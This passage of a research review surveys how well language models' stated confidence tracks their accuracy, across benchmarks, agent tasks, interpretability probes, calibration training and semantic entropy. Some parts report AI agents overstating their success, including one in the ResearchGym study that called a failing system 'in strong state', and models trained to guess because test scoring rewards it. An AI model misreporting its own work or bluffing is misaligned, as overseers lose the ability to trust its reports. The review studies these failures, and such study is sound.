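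One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, was right 70.5% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.105, about level with the best models. One person is too small a sample to show how models compare with people in general. The scoring rule also favoured models that refused to answer, which they often did because a question asked for words from a copyrighted book. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, so those models avoided the penalty for a confident mistake.

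### The newest models

Calibration figures for the newest models are incomplete. The longest record is Scale Labs' public *Humanity's Last Exam* table, which tracks models on 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists. Its calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in ECE, so the two measures are not comparable.

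When *Humanity's Last Exam* first appeared, models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80 points. As of 7 August 2025, the top model in Scale AI's results table for the exam had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50 points. In the version of the table updated on 17 September 2026, the top model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points.

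Rising accuracy alone would reduce the error, so the drop doesn't necessarily show growing self-knowledge. A model that always stated 94% would have an error of 84 points at 10% accuracy and 39 points at 55%. The models in second and third place in 2026 are more informative because they are almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but have errors of 20 and 51 points. Some developers have evidently found a way to make models much less confident on hard questions, though not all use it. The table also lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 46.1% accuracy, with no calibration figure.

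The exam also exaggerates overconfidence. Its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had failed to answer correctly, which favours questions on which models are confidently wrong. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a July 2025 estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A model that confidently gives the true answer to such a question is marked wrong and so appears overconfident.

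The same article reproduces Scale's figures for 18 February 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a calibration error of 50 and Claude Opus 4.6 an error of 46. These two models had the best Brier scores in *Confidence Bench*. Even allowing for the different measures, their good results on one set of questions did not carry over to a harder set.

Developers' reports often measure something slightly different from whether stated confidence tracks correctness. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers. This shows that the model is more willing to answer, but not whether its stated percentages are accurate. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave verdicts more consistent with their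 stated confidence than their predecessors did, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

Current models are not always overconfident. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, describes a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that had to predict whether turnout in New York's 2025 mayoral election would exceed 1.3 million. The agent estimated 1.34 million from earlier elections, but dismissed the estimate as unstable and gave a probability of only 25%. More than two million people voted. One forecast proves little about calibration, but this one illustrates how a model can err by being too cautious.

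### Predicting success on whole tasks

Models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a long series of steps such as searching the web or editing and running code. Their users need to know whether the whole job will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target for an agent's confidence at step *t* as the probability of eventual success, *Y* = 1, given everything that has happened so far, *h<sub>t</sub>*:

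$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

The target is the final outcome because many different steps can lead to a correct solution, so it often makes little sense to ask whether a single step was right.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Newer Claude models overestimated less and ranked the tasks better, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

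The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts, each of which earned a dollar if the model succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. They chose the tasks so that each model could complete half of them, and they told the model whether it had succeeded after each contract it accepted. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and roughly broke even. The models' choices made sense given their own estimates, so the losses came mainly from overestimating their chances of success.

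Working on a task does not reliably improve a model's estimate of its chance of success. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repairs and asked for a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They quickly gained confidence in repairs that would succeed, which at first improved the ranking, but then slowly gained confidence in those that would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others, unlike in LifeEval. One possible reason is that a LifeEval question contains the information a model needs to estimate its chances, whereas the obstacles in a software repair may be hidden until late.

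*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found larger errors on 100 harder programming tasks. After an agent finished a task, a second agent built on the same model inspected the new code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Mean estimate after the task | Actual success | AUROC before the task | AUROC after the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
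| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better before any code existed than after inspecting the finished code. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing the solution helped. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code raises the reviewing model's confidence. Telling the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, which improved calibration but not the ranking. For the other two, estimates fell more for bad code than for good code, though this too could be due to chance.

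Claude's doubt during a task was no more informative. Its mean estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, and it fell about as much for tasks that succeeded as for those that failed.

Results were more encouraging on research tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models answer difficult questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. Confidence stated at the end of a task had a mean AUROC of 0.85, better than any measure based on token probabilities. The models therefore ranked their answers well, but their stated confidence was far too high, with an ECE of 0.34.

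Halfway through an attempt, no measure had a mean AUROC above 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction, which happened at least once in 87% of attempts on one set of questions. Confidence stated early therefore often referred to a line of search that the agent later dropped. Agents writing and running code changed direction less often, and their confidence halfway through was more informative, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78.

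At the end of the coding tasks, these AUROCs reached 0.79 to 0.87, compared with the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found. The agents in Li's study had run commands and seen the results, whereas Kaddour's reviewers could only read the code. That may explain part of the difference, although the tasks and models also differed. A high AUROC across many tasks may also be partly due to stated confidence being lower on harder tasks, rather than dropping when a particular attempt has gone wrong.

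Smaller models tend to be worse at predicting success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three open models to estimate their chances on 189 command-line tasks before starting. On the easier set, GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 points, while Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a personal device, overestimated by 38. On the harder set, they overestimated by 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell, which is the hard-easy effect again. Both models estimated an 88% chance of success on one task, which GLM-5.2 completed in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

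Agents can also be overoptimistic when they aren't asked to state their confidence as a number. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that declared its machine-learning system to be "in strong state" without having compared the system's average score, about 17, with the standard method's 3,395.

### Using the ranking without trusting the number

These results support using stated confidence to decide which answers to check first. In Li and colleagues' research tasks, 95% of the attempts that ended with confidence below 80% failed, compared with about 62% of all attempts. These low-confidence attempts included 46% of all failures. A cut-off of 90% flagged 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged attempts had failed. Restarting attempts that ended with low confidence also improved accuracy more than interrupting the agent midway, for a similar number of steps.

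The cut-offs worked because Li and colleagues could compare confidence with results on the same kind of task. They needed those results to learn that attempts with a stated confidence below 80 failed 95% of the time. That failure rate would be different for another model or task, and in Kaddour and colleagues' code reviews, ranking by confidence was close to chance. Stated confidence is therefore well established as a way to rank answers to questions and some finished tasks by how likely they are to be correct, but no study here justifies taking a model's percentage at face value on a new kind of task.

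## Where does stated confidence come from, and can training improve it?

When a model answers "protamine" and adds "90%", there are three possible explanations for the number. On the self-knowledge account, the network holds a signal of whether its answer is right, and the model reports that signal. On the difficulty account, the model judges how hard the question looks, which another capable model could do equally well. On the imitation account, the model gives the kind of number people write after such an answer, which has little to do with its own chance of being right.

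If a model's stated confidence comes from self-knowledge, the model should predict its own mistakes better than another model can. If it comes from judging how difficult the question is, the model should have no such advantage. If it is imitation, it should depend on wording and habit, and hardly at all on what the network computes about the answer. More than one of these explanations can be partly true, since a model could judge difficulty and then express the result in the round numbers that people favour.

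### A signal that the stated number does not follow

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a signal of accuracy in the activations of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked only for an answer, another asked only how confident the model was that it could answer correctly, and a third asked for both. They sampled 50 answers to each question and treated the share that were correct as the model's true chance of success. They then fitted a linear probe to predict this share from activations recorded before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence.

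Each probe is a list of weights, which defines a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions *u* and *v* agree:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the accuracy direction and the stated-confidence direction stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it when it writes a percentage.

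The geometry supports a weaker conclusion. Two perpendicular probes can still give correlated readings if the activations tend to vary along both directions together. The result also depends on how the directions are computed. When Miao and Ungar compared differences between average activations instead of probe weights, the cosine reached 0.26 with the confidence-only prompt and −0.63 when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one reply. Because the accuracy probe uses activations from the question, before any answer exists, it may be detecting how hard the question is, which would fit the difficulty account as well as it fits self-knowledge.

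Miao and Ungar next changed the stated number by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model writes. To find the vector, they put each question to the model with 11 different instructions about how confident to be. They took the average activations when the model stated more than 75%, subtracted the average when it stated less than 25%, and averaged these differences over many questions. The steered activations are

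$$\tilde h = h + \alpha \hat v$$

where α sets the strength. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B stated 45% on average without steering, 18% with α at −0.75 and 86% with α at 0.75.

To calibrate the model, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, then chose the α that would on average make the model state that percentage. ECE on mathematics fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. These improvements are large, but the steered percentage is the probe's estimate passed on as text, and anyone with the access needed for steering could display that estimate directly. The experiment therefore shows that the information is present and that the stated number can be adjusted, but not that the model can use the information unaided.

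### When confidence forms, and what it measures

A model might work out its confidence only when asked for it, or it might do so while answering and store the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly on trivia questions with Gemma 3 27B. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break and then the place for a confidence rating. A language model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on later text.

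Kumaran and colleagues copied the activations at the line break from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The high rating fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. The reverse swap raised a low rating, and swaps between questions with similar ratings had smaller effects. They also blocked information from passing between positions. Blocking it from the question and answer to the rating position changed the rating in about 10% of trials, no more than a control did. Blocking it from the line break to the rating position changed the rating in about 21%. The model had apparently assessed the answer by the time it reached the line break, and retrieved that assessment later.

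The stored assessment is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Interfering with the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on stated confidence. This counts against pure imitation, because stated confidence depends on something the network computes about the particular answer. Gemma's stated confidence was still slightly worse than the answer's average token probability at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

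A model's stated confidence may reflect its willingness to stand by an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a follow-up by Kumaran, models answered and rated their confidence, then chose in a separate step between giving the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". In four models without long reasoning, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 on the labelled scale, compared with 0.02 for token probability.

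The gap between how well stated confidence predicts the model's choice and how well it predicts correctness could be trivial. If the model chooses by applying a cut-off to its confidence, confidence will predict the choice very well even if it carries information only about correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, but its predictions of correctness were close to chance. Four reasoning models also showed the gap.

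*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a related result for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. When asked for the occupation of the politician Henry Feilden, the model answered "architect". Replacing such wrong answers with other plausible wrong answers, such as "priest", lowered the model's confidence on average. The components that write the confidence therefore respond to which answer the model chose, but little to whether it is true. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw the same preference for a model's own answers when they changed who appeared to have written an answer. Some wrong answers received almost no confidence when they appeared to come from the user, but up to 60% when they appeared to be the model's own.

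Probes can have this problem as well. A probe fitted to right and wrong answers may learn to detect whether the model judges an answer correct, because that judgement usually matches the truth. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) collected cases in which the two conflict, for example when a model calculates that 14 × 14 is 197 and gives an 86% probability that this is correct. In four models of up to 14 billion parameters, probes fitted to correctness often ranked wrong answers that the model judged correct above right answers that it judged wrong. A probe's good AUROC is therefore weak evidence for an internal signal of truth. Because Lu selected these conflicts deliberately, the result does not show how often a probe would mislead in ordinary use.

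### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) directly tested the self-knowledge account in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU multiple-choice questions were correct. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen judged both its own answers and Llama's better than Llama did. Qwen is the stronger model on these questions, so it more often knew the right answer and could recognise a wrong one.

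To remove that advantage, Xiao and colleagues hid the answers and asked only whether the model would get the question right. The two predictors were then about equally accurate on either model, at 77.6% and 78.2% in one comparison. If Llama had useful private information about its own abilities, it should have predicted its own performance more accurately than the other predictor did.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the past successes and failures of eight models. The result, which they call a generalized correctness model, estimates the chance that an answer is right, given the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it.

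| Source of the confidence, on MMLU | Llama3.1-8B: AUROC | Llama3.1-8B: ECE | Gemma3-27B: AUROC | Gemma3-27B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.805 | 0.160 | 0.738 | 0.160 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on that model's record | 0.857 | 0.017 | 0.811 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on eight models' records | 0.890 | 0.023 | 0.865 | 0.029 |

Records from other models helped because models tend to get the same questions wrong. The generalized model even ranked the answers of Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini. For this purpose, a separate model with a record of past results is a better source of confidence than the answering model's own report.

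But the overlap between models could also hide some real self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On those questions, a signal that predicts whether model B is right also predicts whether model A is right. They therefore trained probes on all the questions but compared the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

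On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations then consistently outperformed probes on another model's by about 5%, but in mathematics they had no advantage. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the factual advantage comes from memory, since whether a model can retrieve a particular fact depends on its own training. This explanation fits the small differences Kadavath and colleagues found between two models trained on different text. Both results concern numbers that researchers trained a system to extract, so they give only an upper limit on how much self-knowledge contributes to stated confidence.

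Results on other kinds of self-report are also mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own token probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

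### Imitation and the sceptical case

Models plausibly imitate human statements of confidence, because their training text contains many of them. Imitation would explain why GPT-5.2 favoured multiples of five even on a scale that ended at 73. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research in which phrases such as "I'm sure" in a prompt changed models' accuracy, and expressions of high certainty lowered it. The results suggested that models' confidence scores mimic the language of their training text.

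In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace stated confidence to particular training texts. They mainly used OLMo models, whose training data is public. For each reply, they retrieved ten texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for confidence and the number given. They estimated each text's influence by checking whether training on it would change the model in a similar way to training on the reply. They then compared texts from the two groups, and divided the number of comparisons in which the text about the subject had more influence by the number in which the text about confidence did.

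The ratio was 0.78 in OLMo2-13B, so generic wording about confidence had more influence there, but it was 1.42 in the smaller OLMo2-7B. This is mixed support for imitation at best. When Xia and colleagues left the stated number out of the calculation, the ratios barely changed, to 0.75 and 1.41. They take this as a sign the method is robust, but it also means the measure hardly depends on the confidence the model stated.

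Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, take the most sceptical position. They argue that a model's stated confidence is only more text, because a model learns from human writing how confident people sound but not how often they are right, and that developers therefore have to add calibration from outside, for instance through temperature scaling. For consequential decisions, they recommend models trained directly on numerical records. All three are affiliated with Duo Dimensio, a company that promotes such models.

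Stated confidence can be informative even though it is generated text, just as the generated answer "protamine" can be right. It is informative if the process that generates the number depends on something related to correctness, and the swapping experiments show that it depends on an assessment of the answer. A scan classifier also needs labelled cases before anyone can trust its percentages, so the need for outside data is not specific to language models. The sceptics are right that training a model to predict text does not directly reward accurate stated percentages, but further training can.

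### What post-training does to calibration

A model's first training does reward accurate probabilities, but only for tokens. If a sentence in the training text continues with one word 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the training error is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Preference training replaces this target with a reward for responses that people like. Suppose the first word earns an average reward of 0.8 and the second 0.2. A model that chooses the first word with probability *x* earns

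$$0.8x + 0.2(1-x)$$

which is highest when *x* is 1. The best policy is always to choose the first word, so its token probability no longer reflects the 80%. Developers usually restrain this drift, but Kadavath and colleagues gave the same reason for the poor calibration of their own preference-trained model.

OpenAI's GPT-4 is the usual historical example of how post-training affects calibration. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), post-training barely changed the model's average score on multiple-choice exams, from 73.7% to 74.0%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites the same report as evidence that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. It adds that preference training can make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

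Researchers disagree about which stage of training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes the harm to instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and replies, and found little further harm from preference training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compared preference-trained models with corrected versions of the same models. The uncorrected versions had the worst calibration. Additional training aimed at calibration reduced the error more than temperature scaling did, so the harm is partly reversible.

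### Why guessing pays

Even a well-calibrated model will write falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

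Such a model could still say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They argue that this guessing persists after post-training because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests reward guessing.

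Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. If it admits ignorance on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it can expect eight more right answers and a score of 68, along with 32 falsehoods. Now let each wrong answer cost *c* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right is worth, on average,

$$p - c(1-p)$$

and beats "I don't know" only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. Guessing on all 40 questions would cut its expected score from 60 to 36.

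This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it does not fully explain why they state 95% confidence. A test that marks only the answer rewards neither inflated percentages nor accurate ones. Training a model to state accurate percentages requires a reward that depends on the percentage it states.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* after reasoning. The reward starts with *z*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts the squared error used in the Brier score:

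$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, averaging over the two outcomes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term penalizes any difference between the stated confidence and the true probability, so the average score is highest when *q* = *p*. With a 60% chance of being right, a model scores 0.36 on average by stating 60%, 0.27 by stating 90% and 0.20 by stating 100%. When *q* = *p*, the average score is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

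A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *q* and the outcome, a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.48 on average by stating 60% and only 0.40 by stating 100%, so training would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

A proper scoring rule can still favor wrong answers when it is added to a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score is proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. If a model has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence, its average combined reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. It would score higher by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence, which earns 0. With the Brier term, the first approach earns an average of 0.25 and the second still earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward encourages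 both correct answers and calibrated confidence for any proper rule whose penalties are suitably bounded.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that require information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from some questions, so that low confidence was sometimes justified. They then tested the trained models on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | ECE, trained task | AUROC, trained task | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
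|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond text prediction | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the correctness-only reward, the model was right 63% of the time, its ECE was 0.37 and its AUROC was exactly chance. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same figures. Adding the Brier term made the model's confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy. The separate confidence model did nearly as well on the trained task, which again suggests that judging an answer requires little knowledge that only the model that wrote it has. It did worse on new tasks, where a model trained jointly to answer and to rate its answers may have an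 advantage.

### Training needs examples of doubt

A proper scoring rule gives a model its best expected score when it states its actual confidence, but training can still fail to produce that behavior. Cacioli's preregistered experiment with Gemma 3 4B, which failed, illustrates one obstacle. Cacioli tried to train the model to state the confidence implied by ten repeated answers to each question. To avoid training on wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the questions whose most common answer was right. That left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, nearly all with a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

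Restoring the 893 excluded questions later raised AUROC to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions as a check, AUROC was 0.501, so the gain did not come merely from practice in writing percentages. The percentages were still inaccurate, with answers given 95% confidence right 77% of the time and those given 5% right 22% of the time. This change was also exploratory, since Cacioli devised it after seeing why the planned version had failed.

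Reinforcement learning can have the same problem. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B and two other current reasoning models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before any calibration training, the models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, and they gave high confidence to wrong answers too. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the rewards its own replies receive, so it learns little about percentages it rarely states.

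Wang and colleagues show this by treating each possible percentage as an action. If the model writes percentage *i* with probability π<sub>i</sub>, *u<sub>i</sub>* is its expected reward and *J* is the average reward, the pressure to write it more or less often is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i (u_i - J)$$

where η<sub>i</sub> is the logit for that percentage. If 30% would be the honest reply but the model writes it only once in a thousand attempts, the learning signal in its favour is at most a thousandth of the range of possible rewards.

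Training Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The model moved between a few high confidence values until its average was about right, but it did not learn to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues themselves did improve AUROC, possibly because they started with a model that had no post-training.

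Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own mark, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. They use equal numbers of examples at each target value. For wrong answers, they train the model on the confidence but not on the faulty reasoning. This initial training improved calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods, with similar accuracy.

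### New kinds of question

On unfamiliar questions, training improves the ranking of answers by confidence more reliably than it improves the stated percentages. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, AUROC was 0.69 on the trained task and 0.68 on new tasks, but ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. That was still about half the untrained model's ECE on the new tasks. Training that rewarded only correctness made calibration on those tasks slightly worse than no training.

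The generalized correctness model behaved similarly when Xiao and colleagues moved it from MMLU to trivia. Its AUROC of 0.896 matched that of a predictor trained on trivia, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for that predictor. Recalibrating it on 5% of the trivia data, roughly 700 marked answers, reduced its ECE to 0.031. Marking that many answers is straightforward when each question has a short official answer, as trivia questions do.

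## Why is free text harder to calibrate than a label?

Unlike an answer to a trivia question, a summary of a patient's week in hospital can't be checked against an official answer. Free text also has no fixed list of possible replies, and differently worded replies can mean the same thing. A long reply can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and it can mislead by leaving something out. Before checking a model's confidence in such text, evaluators have to decide what the confidence refers to and how to grade the text.

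### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that free-text answers are not mutually exclusive as a scan classifier's labels are, because one sentence usually means the same as many others. Working out from token probabilities how strongly a model favours "pulmonary embolism" would require adding up the probabilities of every sentence with that meaning. Nobody can list them all, so Kuhn and colleagues call a Brier score for meanings intractable. Stated confidence avoids this sum because the model gives one number for one finished answer.

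Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings. The first step is to sample several answers to one question, as for sample agreement. Next, a smaller language model compares the replies and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. It reads them together with the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as equivalent. In a check against 300 hand-labelled replies, this grouping was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given passage. The last step computes the entropy of the groups, where *p*(*c*) is the probability that a reply has meaning *c*:

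$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

The original version estimates *p*(*c*) from token probabilities. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a version that counts the replies in each group instead. This version needs only the model's text and works about as well.

Suppose a model gives ten diagnoses for the same breathless patient. Six mean pulmonary embolism, three mean pneumonia and one means pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. The semantic entropy is

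$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten replies are worded differently and each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten completely different diagnoses would give the same figure, so counting wordings hides the fact that the model mostly favours one diagnosis. An entropy of 0.90 is not a probability of being right, however. It can rank answers by how doubtful they are, but turning it into a percentage requires marked answers, as with any other score.

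The result also depends on how finely the smaller model divides meanings. "Massive pulmonary embolism" implies "pulmonary embolism", but not the reverse, so a strict rule counts them as different meanings. If two of the six embolism replies said "massive", the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.28. That rise reflects real doubt only if the difference would change the treatment. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which their method wrongly flagged a correct answer because some replies gave a full date and others only the year.

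In Kuhn and colleagues' tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 for telling right trivia answers from wrong ones. Counting the different meanings among ten replies reached 0.79, because the replies had an average of 3.9 meanings when the answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Farquhar and colleagues reported average AUROCs across 30 combinations of models and question sets of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. The classifier did worse when the questions differed from its training data, whereas semantic entropy needs no training. These models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are several generations old.

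### An error in every sample

If all ten replies say pneumonia and the patient has an embolism, the semantic entropy is zero, the same as for a model that is consistently right. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and aim to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The three different wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai are also confabulations. An error that the model learned from its training data may instead appear in every reply.

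Models repeat the same wrong answer often enough to matter. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when Llama 3 8B wrongly answered questions drawn from Wikipedia passages, its ten replies were identical about 12% of the time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some sets of questions, nearly half of the answers on which all samples agree are wrong.

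The problem looks worse in a test of newer models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) used seven sets of questions, several about finance. Depending on the set, all the samples fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of wrong answers. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62, so on some sets it was no better than guessing.

The way Pawar and colleagues grouped the replies probably explains part of this. They compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, instead of checking whether two replies implied each other. Two readings of a handwritten cheque that differ by one digit may have almost the same embedding. On the cheques and a set of financial summaries, a measure that used the degree of similarity between replies, without grouping them, reached AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.75. Standard semantic entropy, which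 relies on the groups, was at chance on both. The replies evidently differed in ways that the grouping hid.

Token probabilities can sometimes reveal an error that every sample repeats. For GPT-5.4, a score that Pawar and colleagues built from these probabilities had a higher AUROC than standard semantic entropy on all seven sets. But the score can also miss such errors, because between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers whose samples all agreed had lower token uncertainty than a typical correct answer.

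Another option is to reword the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rewords the question from errors that recur under every wording. It uses "confabulation" for the recurring errors, which is almost the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word. Asking in five different ways which drug reverses heparin may reveal an error that depends on the wording, but not one that the model makes however the question is worded.

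### Twenty claims at 95% each

A hospital letter may state a diagnosis, several test results, a drug, a dose and a follow-up date. Some of these claims can be true and others false, so confidence in the letter as a whole is hard to interpret. Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to score claims one at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split the text into 150 claims and generated questions that each claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they averaged the entropy over each claim's questions. This average identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

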